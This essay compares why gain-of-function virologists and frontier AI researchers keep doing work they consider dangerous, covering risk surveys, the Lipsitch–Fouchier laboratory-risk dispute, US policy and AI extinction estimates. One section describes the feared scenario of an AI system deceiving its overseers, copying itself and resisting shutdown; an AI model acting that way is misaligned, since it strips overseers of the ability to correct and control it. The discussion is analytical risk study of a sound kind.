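# Why researchers continue work they consider dangerous, in virology and in AI

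## The puzzle and the two fields

Some scientists keep working in a field that they believe could kill very large numbers of people. People ask why most often about two groups. A small number of virologists alter dangerous viruses in ways that could start a pandemic if a virus escaped from the laboratory or someone copied the work to cause harm. At the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, some researchers say that such systems might one day kill most or all of humanity. The virologists have been answering their critics for about fifteen years, long enough for social scientists to survey and interview them, and AI researchers now give similar answers.

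A researcher in this position holds three claims:

1. My field has a substantial chance of killing very many people.
2. Nobody should add to such a chance without a strong reason.
3. I continue to work in the field.

The claims are hard to reconcile, but they contradict each other only if continuing the work adds to the chance of harm and the researcher has no strong reason to continue. In most of their explanations, scientists try to deny one of these two conditions.

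Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, is a clear example. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger in 2026 put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) under human control. Hubinger wrote this in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, while still employed at Anthropic.

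### Seven reasons for not quitting

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some onlookers concluded that the signatories didn't mean it or had a hidden motive, since so many of them kept building AI. Daniel Eth set out seven reasons researchers keep working on AI in *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* (2023), written for a lay audience, without defending or condemning the people who hold them. Several of the reasons concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people can.

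| Reason for continuing | How it answers the puzzle |
|---|---|
| My specific research isn't risky | The field is dangerous, but my work adds nothing to the danger |
| AGI is inevitable, and likelier to go well if I am involved | My leaving would not remove the danger, and my presence reduces it |
| AGI is far enough away that I can keep working for now | The field is not dangerous yet, and I continue only for the time being |
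| I am committed to science for its own sake | Knowledge is a strong enough reason |
| The benefits of AGI outweigh even a risk of extinction | I do add to the danger, and the benefits justify it |
| Advancing AI lowers catastrophic risk on balance, because it reduces other risks | I add to one danger and take away more from the rest |
| AGI is worth having even if it causes human extinction | Extinction would not be so bad as to forbid the work |

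Nobody on Eth's list says that AI is safe, because Eth was writing about people who worry about it. Virologists, however, commonly deny that their work is dangerous. In 2014 hundreds of scientists signed a statement of confidence in existing laboratory safety standards. The puzzle doesn't apply to a virologist who sincerely believes that statement, since they don't consider their work dangerous.

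The second row combines two arguments that need different evidence. The replaceability argument is that continuing is permissible because someone else would do the same work anyway. The insider argument is that careful people should do dangerous work because otherwise less careful people will lead it. These conflict, because if a successor would do exactly the same work, having a careful person do it doesn't make it go better. A researcher who makes both arguments has to say that a successor would work as fast but less carefully, which is a claim about particular people and could easily be false.

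The third row has weakened over time. Someone who thought in 2023 that AGI was decades away could work on AI without worrying, but Axios described a single year of dramatic gains in AI systems' ability to act on their own, attack computer networks and speed up AI research.

Virologists give several of the same answers. "You cannot tell scientists what to work on," Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, said in a 2014 podcast that features in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*. His reason was that no one knows where the next good result will come from, so his position is partly a commitment to free inquiry and partly a bet on future benefits. Others argue that altering a virus carries a small risk but removes a larger one by helping the world prepare for natural pandemics. This argument has the same form as the one in the sixth row.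 Sean Goedecke offered a version for AI in a 2026 blog post on why people who fear AI still build it, arguing that a system powerful enough to end humanity is also powerful enough to save it.

### Dual-use and gain-of-function research

Dual-use research has beneficial aims, but others could use its results to cause harm. An old example is Fritz Haber's synthesis of ammonia in 1909, which gave Germany both fertilisers and munitions during the First World War, as The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* recounts. The process later transformed farming across the world. So much of biology is dual-use that American officials have written rules for a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern".

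Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Biologists do this all the time, mostly without danger to anyone. The public dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly, and from here on the term refers only to those. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who has advised the US government on such work, told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the kind that causes concern. Simon Wain-Hobson, a retired virologist at the Pasteur Institute who wants it banned, guessed on Undark's podcast *Should We Make Viruses More Dangerous* that it makes up less than 0.01% of funded virology. So a virologist who says "my field" may mean all of virology or about a dozen laboratories, and the first claim of the puzzle is far more plausible when it is made about those laboratories.

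### The H5N1 experiments and the rules that followed

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed around half of the people known to have caught it. Only about a thousand people had caught it in two decades, by The New Atlantis' count, because it does not spread readily from person to person. In 2011 two teams working separately, one led by Ron Fouchier and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects, which aimed to find out whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic.

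A federal advisory board first recommended that journals print the two papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, while the argument continued, Fouchier, Kawaoka and dozens of other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to about a year. Meanwhile, the authors revised their papers, the board changed its mind, and both papers appeared that spring. Imperiale, who sat on the board, found the public-health case for publishing persuasive, but he remembered thinking on the journey home, "what if something bad does happen?"

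At that stage the board worried mainly that someone would misuse the research as a recipe for a weapon. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who was also a member at the time, told the Undark podcast that people now worry more about a virus escaping from a laboratory. A run of American accidents in the summer of 2014 helped cause this shift. Dozens of employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax, someone found vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus, and news broke that the CDC had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. That July, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and about twenty others met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement, and hundreds signed a rival statement expressing confidence in existing standards.

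In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. After the pause ended in 2017, a committee inside the Department of Health and Human Services judged proposals one at a time, sometimes very slowly. One team that applied to NIH in February 2022 learned in July 2024 that the committee had turned it down, partly because after so long the results might no longer be useful.

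President Trump signed an executive order in May 2025 that restricted the research far more heavily and called for a new policy within 120 days. NIH began suspending projects, but the deadline passed with no policy, as Reason (2025) reported that September. The policy came on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers any experiment that meets two conditions. The experiment must aim for, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, and helping it resist vaccines or drugs. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society. If an experiment only might lead to such an outcome, an agency can fund it only after an independent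 review body finds that it falls outside the ban. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Much of the system is not yet running. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, the projects that NIH had flagged were still paused in late November 2026, awaiting instructions from NIH. The ban also covers only federally funded research. For privately funded experiments, the government has so far promised only that a working group will consider further measures.

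### What frontier AI companies do, and what their staff fear

A frontier AI company trains the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Its engineers start with a neural network, a program with a vast quantity of adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers on enormous amounts of text and other data until the network predicts the data well. Further training turns the network into a product that answers questions, writes software and carries out long tasks by itself. The company sells access to the model and starts on a stronger one. Some of its staff do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable, and some do safety research, which is meant to make them controllable and harmless. A single project can do both, so it is hard to sort employees into those who add to the danger and those who reduce it.

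The catastrophes these people fear fall roughly into two kinds. In one, someone uses a capable model to help design a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. In the other, the AI system itself escapes human control by deceiving its overseers, copying itself elsewhere and resisting shutdown. Many researchers fear above all that AI will begin to improve AI faster than anyone can follow, because the resulting systems might be too capable for their makers to restrain. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without better methods. "If that happens then most people could die," he wrote in 2026, in the week he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee.

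### Field risk, contribution and counterfactual difference

"My work is dangerous" can refer to any of three quantities, and much confusion comes from switching between them. As an invented example, suppose that a field employs 1,000 people who do equal shares of the work, and that the field has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. The 10% is the *field risk*, the probability that the field as a whole causes a catastrophe. One researcher's *contribution* is the part of that risk their work adds, here a thousandth of 10%, or 0.01 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, even this small contribution amounts to 800,000 deaths in expectation (the added probability multiplied by the number of deaths).

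The *counterfactual difference* is how much the risk would change if the researcher stopped, after everyone else had reacted. It depends on who takes over the job:

| After one researcher resigns | Field risk | Counterfactual difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes over the work | 9.99% | Falls by 0.01 points |
| A successor does nine-tenths as much | 9.999% | Falls by 0.001 points |
| A successor does the same work equally well | 10% | None |
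| A less careful successor adds half as much risk again | 10.005% | Rises by 0.005 points |

In this example, the contributions of all 1,000 people add up to the field risk, but the counterfactual differences need not. If the employer can replace any one person perfectly, each of the 1,000 can truthfully say that resigning would change nothing. Yet together they produce the whole 10% risk, which would vanish if they all left and nobody took their places. Real risks do not divide so evenly, since one discovery may matter more than a hundred others, but even with unequal shares, a group can cause more risk than any one member could prevent by leaving.

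The distinction also sorts the seven reasons. "My research isn't risky" is about the researcher's own contribution, and "AGI is inevitable" is about whether the outcome would differ without the researcher. Neither lowers the field risk. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that an engineer may expect AI to kill everyone and still discount their own part in it. Those two beliefs may be consistent.

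### Where virology and AI differ

Virologists are useful evidence about AI researchers only so far as their situations match, and one of the differences between them is money. In the United States, NIH has historically paid for gain-of-function research, so a president could halt most of it by withholding grants. Frontier AI companies run largely on private capital, so officials have no grants to withdraw. Many employees of these companies also own shares, and Axios reported that a forthcoming stock-market listing could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A virologist's grant keeps a laboratory and a career going but does not make anyone rich. This difference is useful because where virologists without equity give the same explanation for continuing their work as AI researchers with it, equity cannot be the whole cause.

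The work is also organized differently. A gain-of-function experiment has a title, a protocol and a principal investigator, and a committee can read the proposal and refuse it. Lipsitch and a co-author used the rate at which laboratory pathogens infect the people who handle them to argue that each study carries a small but real risk of starting a pandemic. An AI model comes out of years of work on chips, data, software and training methods by thousands of people, most of whom never do anything that looks dangerous. This makes it much harder to estimate how much one AI researcher contributes to the risk, and easier for that researcher to believe "my specific research isn't risky", whether or not it is true.

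The two fields also differ in the kinds of disaster they fear. Both worry about misuse, including the possibility that AI will help someone build a biological weapon. Beyond misuse, virologists mainly worry about accidents. AI researchers also worry that a system could outwit people and escape their control, a risk with no counterpart in virology and no past cases to count. Virologists who disagreed with Lipsitch in 2014 were arguing about how to interpret a record of real infections. An AI researcher's p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or something comparable, is a judgement about a technology without precedent, and inside an AI laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for very great uncertainty.

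## How life scientists judge the danger of their field and of their own work

In August 2007, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, emailed 10,000 American life scientists an invitation to a survey about the misuse of biology. It ran the survey with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and published the results in 2009. The scientists were asked, among other things, how likely research like theirs was to help someone carry out a biological attack. Nobody had put such questions to a broad sample of life scientists before.

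The answers are weaker evidence than the size of the mailing suggests. AAAS had nearly 65,000 members in the life sciences but email addresses for only 24,194 of them, and it drew the 10,000 recipients from that list. Of those, 1,570 (15.7%) finished the questionnaire and another 384 answered part of it. To protect anonymity, AAAS cut the link between names and answers, so nobody could check how the people who replied differed from those who did not. They probably did differ, because a quarter of respondents said they had worked with "select agents" (dangerous microbes and toxins under special government controls), although fewer than a tenth of American life scientists could legally have been doing so at the time. Work done before the controls began explains some of the excess, but people who already cared about the subject may also have been more likely to reply. In *Approach*, the report's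 chapter on methods, the National Academies committee warned that researchers could use the results to suggest hypotheses but not to settle them.

### How likely an attack seemed

For the next five years, respondents estimated on average a 51% chance of a bioterror attack somewhere in the world, a 35% chance of one in the United States, and a 28% chance that knowledge, tools or techniques from dual-use research would facilitate an attack.

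The mean answer of 28% is misleading on its own. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* shows that the median was only 10%, and that the three most common answers were 5%, 10% and 50%, in that order. Since half of the respondents said 10% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 46% for the mean to be 28%. Many scientists thought such an event unlikely and many others thought it about as likely as not, so the mean describes neither group. Some who wrote "50" may have meant only that they didn't know.

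The 28% also does not measure the chance of a catastrophe, because an "act of bioterrorism" need not kill anyone. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in Oregon with salmonella and made about 750 people ill. An attack on that scale would have counted. The question covered only deliberate misuse, so the survey does not estimate the chance of a pathogen escaping by accident.

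Respondents' other answers help explain how they could rate the danger fairly high and continue their work. Three-quarters thought attacks were rare because terrorists prefer other weapons. Half believed someone with college-level training could already find enough on the internet to make a harmful biological agent, and 40% believed the same of journal articles. A scientist who thinks the information is already public can expect an attack and still believe their next paper will add almost nothing to the chance of one.

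### What respondents said about their own work

Of the respondents who were doing or managing research at the time, 16% said some of it had dual-use potential, which the questionnaire defined broadly. A narrower question listed seven categories of experiment that a federal advisory board had identified for possible special review, much like those in the 2026 federal ban. Only 82 people said their research fell into any of these categories.

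Of those 82, 30% (about 25 people) said their research was not dual-use, even though they had placed it on a list of worrying experiments and "dual-use" is the milder label. The National Academies offered a more innocent explanation than the obvious one, that scientists were exempting themselves. The board meant the categories as a first screen and expected reviewers to clear some of the experiments that fell into them. The list was also long and technical, and some respondents may not have read all of it.

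People who do worrying work gave slightly higher estimates of the danger than other people did. Their estimates should have been lower if they protect themselves by playing down the danger of the whole field. The figures below come from the National Academies' *Additional Data and Analysis*, an appendix to the report, and show respondents' average estimates of the chance of dual-use research facilitating an attack.

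| Kind of work | Average among those who did it | Average among those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use research | 28% (196 people) | 25% (1,033 people) |
| One of the seven categories | 31% (74 people) | 25% (1,155 people) |
| Select agents, now or in the past | 30% (416 people) | 27% (1,051 people) |

Individual answers varied so widely that chance could easily account for gaps of three to six points, and the committee concluded that the type of research made no difference. Still, the answers give no evidence that the people closest to the danger deny it.

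The same appendix contains a larger difference, which the committee did not comment on. The 1,229 active researchers in the first two rows averaged about 25%. The mean for all 1,587 people who answered was 28%, so the remaining 358, most of whom were not doing research at the time, must have averaged about 37%. People who work in laboratories every day may underrate the danger, or those who had left research, who were probably older, may have been less familiar with the facts and overrated it. The survey gives no way to choose between these explanations.

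### What they changed, and whom they wanted in charge

Concern about misuse had led 260 of 1,744 respondents, or 15%, to change how they worked. The most common change, made by 156 people, was to limit conversations about their research. Seventy-two had decided against working with particular people, 69 had dropped a project or experiment, and 58 had not sought funding for one. Forty-nine had left an area of research, and only 24 had held back a manuscript. Some respondents' written comments showed hostility towards foreign scientists, which the committee found disturbing, so not all of these changes came from conscience about their own experiments.

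The total surprised most of the committee. At a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in March 2008, 59 attendees, most of them life scientists, guessed how many American life scientists had taken such steps. Forty-three guessed fewer than ten.

Scientists who saw a danger in their own work were much more likely to have acted, though most reported no change. Among those who called their research dual-use, 38% had changed something, compared with 11% of the rest. The true effect could be larger, because scientists who had abandoned dual-use work by 2007 would have answered that they did none. It could also be smaller, if scientists who had made a change were more willing to fill in the survey.

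*Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences* (Burkbank, Wijesinha Rose and colleagues, 2008) reported similar results from a small survey of staff at US national laboratories, done the following year. Half of the 47 respondents said their research had dual-use potential, but only two (4%) placed it in the seven categories. More than two-thirds had discussed the issue with colleagues or managers, but few had changed what they did. Burkbank and colleagues concluded that worry about misuse did not seem to deter respondents from doing the research or publishing it. The respondents had more training on the subject than most, since over half had attended a course on it in 2006.

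Respondents to the 2007 survey trusted the scientist in charge of the experiment most with oversight. Almost 90% agreed that principal investigators should make the first assessment of their own research's dual-use potential. Most also wanted scientific societies to have codes of conduct (82%) and funders to make applicants confirm that they had considered misuse (about 60%). Respondents were evenly split, 40% to 40%, on whether a researcher's institution should review proposals before submission. Only 26% wanted more federal oversight, and 46% opposed it.

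Researchers were more likely to oppose additional federal oversight if it would cover their own work. Among those who called their research dual-use, 60% opposed it, compared with 46% of other active researchers. Roughly a quarter of each group supported it, and fewer of the dual-use researchers were neutral. The dual-use researchers who opposed it may have been protecting their interests, or they may have known better than their colleagues how burdensome the existing rules on select agents were.

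### Interviews in Switzerland

Interviews can show how scientists reason about their own experiments, which surveys cannot. Sabrina Engel-Glatter, a bioethicist at the University of Basel, interviewed 19 microbiologists, virologists and cell biologists in Switzerland for about an hour each between October 2012 and February 2013, soon after the dispute over the ferret experiments. They ranged from doctoral students to full professors. Engel-Glatter and Ienca reported in *Life scientists’ views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research* (2017) that all of them knew about the debate on dual-use research, but almost none had applied it to their own work.

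Some of the scientists reasoned that their pathogen was not very virulent or did not infect people. Others pointed out that they studied how a microbe interacts with its host, or what its genes do, and did not set out to re-engineer it. Many also doubted that a lone attacker or a small group could carry out a biological attack. They thought it would take a proper laboratory and doctoral-level skill, and that explosives were far easier to make.

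These scientists judged their own work correctly by the official definition. Engel-Glatter and Ienca confirmed that none of the projects involved gain-of-function work or met the federal board's criteria. But they suggested that the definition might be too narrow, since it excluded gene-editing methods, for example, and that it might discourage scientists from thinking further. One interviewee did recognise a dual-use side to their research, but only during the interview.

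The two authors also cited the 2007 survey as showing that most scientists whose experiments fell into a category of concern did not see them as dual-use, but the actual figure was 30%. The evidence that scientists exempt their own work is weaker than some people who cite it believe.

By contrast, every interviewee had thought about the risk of a pathogen accidentally escaping from their laboratory. Engel-Glatter and Ienca thought Switzerland's strict laboratory safety rules were part of the reason. None of the interviewees had received training on misuse. Apparent self-protection may therefore in some cases be a lack of practice in thinking about misuse, since these scientists had thought hard about accidents, which they were obliged to consider.

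Most of them accepted some regulation of dual-use research, preferably by scientific bodies, and worried mainly about bureaucracy and losing their freedom to investigate. One said, "The scientist in me says we should publish everything," but added that this was not without danger. They disagreed about blame. One compared researchers to the inventors of the car, who are not responsible for road deaths, while another said that if something went wrong, "it would clearly be my responsibility". Several who did not hold scientists responsible for later misuse still complained that individual scientists were not aware enough of their duties to society.

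Nineteen people in one country cannot represent a profession, and none of them did the experiments that had started the argument. Ron Fouchier offers an example of a scientist judging the danger of a laboratory where a mistake might matter.

### Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation

In December 2014, two months into the federal funding pause, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, tried to put a number on the chance that an experiment with a transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic. Their calculation multiplies the probability of an accident by its consequences. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took these steps:

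1. Between 2004 and 2010, workers in American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment, caught four infections from select agents in the course of about 2,044 laboratory-years of work. That is 0.2% per laboratory per year.
2. If the infection were a readily transmissible flu, the chance of its spreading worldwide would be between 5% and 60%, according to simulations and simpler models. Multiplying gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic in one year.
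3. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's people, then about seven billion. The new strain might kill as few as 1% of those it infected or, if it stayed as lethal as H5N1 appears to be in people, as many as 60%.
4. The expected toll is therefore 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

The paper estimates that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lower figure looks like a mistake. The inputs give about 17 million, and the 2,000 expected deaths are consistent with that number but not with 2 million.

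A second set of records, from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, gave a worse result. Staff in its level 3 laboratories had caught three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every hundred people working full time for a year. At that rate, the expected toll of one person's full-time work for a year is 10,000 to more than 10 million deaths.

The estimate was meant as an illustration for others to challenge, and the paper lists reasons it might be too high. Most such experiments take place in laboratories with extra precautions, vaccines and antiviral drugs might stop an infection or its spread, and a virus that passes between ferrets might not pass between people. The paper also gives reasons the estimate might be too low. For example, the 2,044 laboratory-years included work at other biosafety levels, which dilutes the accident rate for level 3.

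### Fouchier's answer

Fouchier replied a month later, arguing that historical averages were of little use for judging the risk at his own laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. His staff handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets kept below atmospheric pressure, reaching in through sealed gloves, and they worked with animals in pairs so that one could catch the other's mistakes. All had received a vaccine against the H5N1 strain they studied. Their average antibody level was 987, on a scale where 40 counts as protective against seasonal flu. After any possible exposure, they would take the antiviral drug oseltamivir and go into quarantine.

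In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier assigned a number to each of these measures and multiplied the numbers together. With ten people allowed into the laboratory, he expected one of them to be infected less than once in a million years, and to pass the infection on less than once in 33 billion years. He called that risk negligible, noting that the Earth is only about five billion years old.

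The two estimates of a single laboratory's annual chance of an escape that spreads differ by a factor of about 40 million, and eight changes account for the whole difference.

| What Fouchier changed | Basis for the number | Risk divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Counted only viral infections, of which there were none, and treated this as fewer than one instead of four | US accident records | 4 |
| Counted risk per person, for a staff of ten instead of the average of about 34 | US accident records | 3.4 |
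| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | An assumption | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 65% effectiveness in healthy adults | 2.9 |
| Oseltamivir prevents infection | 80% effectiveness when given early | 5 |
| A vaccinated and treated worker sheds less virus | An assumption, with studies cited in support | 100 |
| Quarantine | One household contact at most, instead of about 100 people | 100 |
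| The virus spreads less well in people than a pandemic flu | An assumption | 2 |

Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years depends heavily on three round numbers, a 10 and two 100s, which together divide the risk by 100,000. Without them, the figure falls to 330,000 years. His laboratory would still be about 400 times safer than the one in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation, but his estimate would no longer imply almost no danger.

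He acknowledged that no exact figure existed for the effect of individual safety measures, and he assumed the tenfold improvement because it seemed reasonable. He called his choices conservative, meaning that the true risk was probably lower still.

### Where the safeguards could fail together

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) agreed in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* that Fouchier's extra precautions deserved some credit, but disputed how much. Their argument was stronger than his on several of the inputs.

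They began with the accident record. When no viral infections are seen in 2,044 laboratory-years, a standard statistical rule says the true rate could lie anywhere between zero and three divided by 2,044, or 0.15%, so the record does not prove that the rate is below one in 2,044. The upper limit is barely lower than the 0.2% estimate Fouchier was trying to replace. High-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom had all had viral infections, and laboratories everywhere under-report them.

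They also thought he had counted some protections twice. Many workers in the American records had received vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% already included some infections that occurred despite both. He had assumed that a treated worker would shed a hundredth as much virus, but the clinical evidence suggested a reduction of five to eight times.

The most serious problem with Fouchier's calculation is that it multiplies the effects of his safeguards, which is valid only if each one works or fails independently of the others. The drug and the quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If staff failed to notice one exposure in ten, to take an invented figure, those unnoticed exposures would produce more than a third of all infections, because the drug prevents 80% of the infections that would follow the noticed ones. Nobody would treat or quarantine the workers whose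 exposures went unnoticed, so the two safeguards, each supposed to reduce the chance of onward spread a hundredfold, would together reduce it by perhaps three to five times instead of 10,000. A review that Lipsitch and Inglesby quoted found that in most laboratory infections nobody could identify a direct cause, which suggests that unnoticed exposures are common.

A virus can also leave the laboratory without infecting anyone there. The CDC's 2014 accidents with anthrax and flu, and another with Ebola, began when staff sent out material from a high-containment laboratory that they wrongly believed was safe. Fouchier's cabinets, vaccines and quarantine would not help a technician in another building who opened such a sample without protection.

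Finally, the critics noted that Fouchier's account of his virus had changed. When he first spoke publicly about the ferret experiments, he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He later argued that it had adapted to ferrets and would probably spread less well in people, and he pointed out that none of the six ferrets that caught it through the air had died. Lipsitch and Inglesby observed that six survivors out of six are compatible with a virus that kills as many as 46% of those it infects. Fouchier also had not explained what new evidence had changed his mind. The main reason for the experiments was to learn which bird flu strains threaten people, and a virus that is mild in people would be a poor guide to that.

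Fouchier's argument still had some merit. American laboratories reported eleven infections from 2004 to 2010, none of which killed anyone or passed to another person, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli, Fumanelli and colleagues, 2013). Lipsitch and Inglesby's top figure also assumes a virus that is both very lethal and very easily spread, and nobody knows whether one virus could be both. An average across hundreds of laboratories that work on different microbes poorly describes a laboratory with sealed cabinets and a vaccinated staff of ten.

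### Judging one's own laboratory

Fouchier knew things about his laboratory that no epidemiologist in Boston could know. But that knowledge was mostly about how the safeguards should work, and accidents tend to come from mistakes that the designers did not foresee. Paul Duprex, a virologist who also defended the research, described the same kind of confidence in *Gain-of-function experiments* (Duprex, Fouchier, Imperiale and colleagues, 2014), where he, Fouchier, Lipsitch and two others each answered the same questions. Duprex wrote that he felt secure in a protective suit because the air supply, electricity and exits had several backups, and because the guards, electricians and inspectors were highly professional. He argued that virologists take safety seriously because they do not want to endanger their colleagues or themselves.

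That is a good argument about the risk to virologists, but Lipsitch replied that two accidental infections per thousand laboratory-years may be acceptable only if no one but the worker can fall ill, and not if the infection could start a pandemic. Self-interest gives a scientist a strong reason to avoid infection but very little extra reason to prevent the millions of deaths that might follow.

Experience does little to correct scientists' estimates of the risk, because accidents this rare happen to very few of them. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest rate of 0.1% a year, 97 out of 100 laboratory heads would finish a thirty-year career without starting a pandemic. Fouchier cited a decade of flu transmission studies without a recorded laboratory infection. By 2017, 14 laboratories worldwide were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling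 the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, a 2026 paper. Even if all 14 had been at work for the whole decade, the critics' rate of 0.2% a year would have given about a three in four chance of no infections, so both sides would have predicted a clean record.

An estimate as low as Fouchier's also requires more certainty about the calculation than anyone could have. Suppose there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that he had overlooked a route of escape with the lowest risk in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That chance alone would raise the risk from his laboratory to more than 3,000 times his figure.

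None of this proves that self-interest biased Fouchier's judgement. He declared that he worked in the field, received funding from the European Union and NIH, and held a patent on a related technique. Lipsitch, who had campaigned publicly against the experiments, also had a position to defend. Either cognitive dissonance or sincere pride in a well-run laboratory could lead a scientist to choose favourable numbers. One calculation, written by a scientist whose research was under threat, is not enough evidence to tell which is more common.

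Lipsitch and Inglesby had proposed that people with no personal stake should direct the risk assessment, as they do in peer review. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, later produced a detailed assessment. It put the chance that an accident in American research of this type would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Gryphon thought the work safer than Lipsitch and Inglesby did, since its range covers the whole country and they had given 0.01% to 0.1% for a single laboratory. But even Gryphon's lowest figure, equivalent to one pandemic every 50,000 years, is as much risk as 660,000 laboratories would pose if each were as safe as Fouchier believed his to be.

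## How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

AI has no counterpart to the accident records that Lipsitch and Inglesby used, so most figures for its danger come from asking people to guess. The guesses depend heavily on who makes them. The median answer to nearly the same question was 5% among people who publish AI research, 25% among people who lead work on preventing an AI catastrophe, and about 50% in the audience of a public event at Harvard.

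### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers. In the summer of 2022 it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) took part. In October 2023 it tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 in any of six leading venues. It offered them $50 each and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 2,778 (15%) took part.

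Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Nearly every respondent answered two questions about the worst outcomes. In the first, they were told to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the second, they gave the probability of human extinction or some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts randomly assigned three versions of this second question.

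| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run result, as one of five possibilities | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

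The median probability given for loss of control is twice the median for AI ending or disempowering humanity in any way. These answers look inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of those ways and cannot be likelier than all of them together. But the shares of people who gave at least 10% differ by only four points, which could be chance. People answer these questions in round numbers, so when about half of them say 10% or more, a few extra people can move the median from 5% to 10%.

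Wording had a larger effect on the means. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2% to the general extinction question. This was about three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. When respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, the mean for the worst outcome was only 9%, even though that question assumed extremely capable AI, which should have made the risk higher. Perhaps estimating the other four outcomes reminded people how many other ways things could go.

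Other surveys from those years gave similar or lower figures. Grace and her co-authors cite a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" result was 2%. In a 2022 forecasting project, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38%.

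All of these answers are old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but it does not appear to have published them.

### Are the numbers baseless?

When the 2023 survey results came out, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Several people who had been sent the survey objected to it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already expect doom, and he disliked having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He said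 the survey invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen, and drew attention away from harms AI is already causing.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also questioned the sample. She pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that busy senior people ignore survey invitations. Other critics noted that some of the funding came from organisations tied to effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the gravest threats to humanity.

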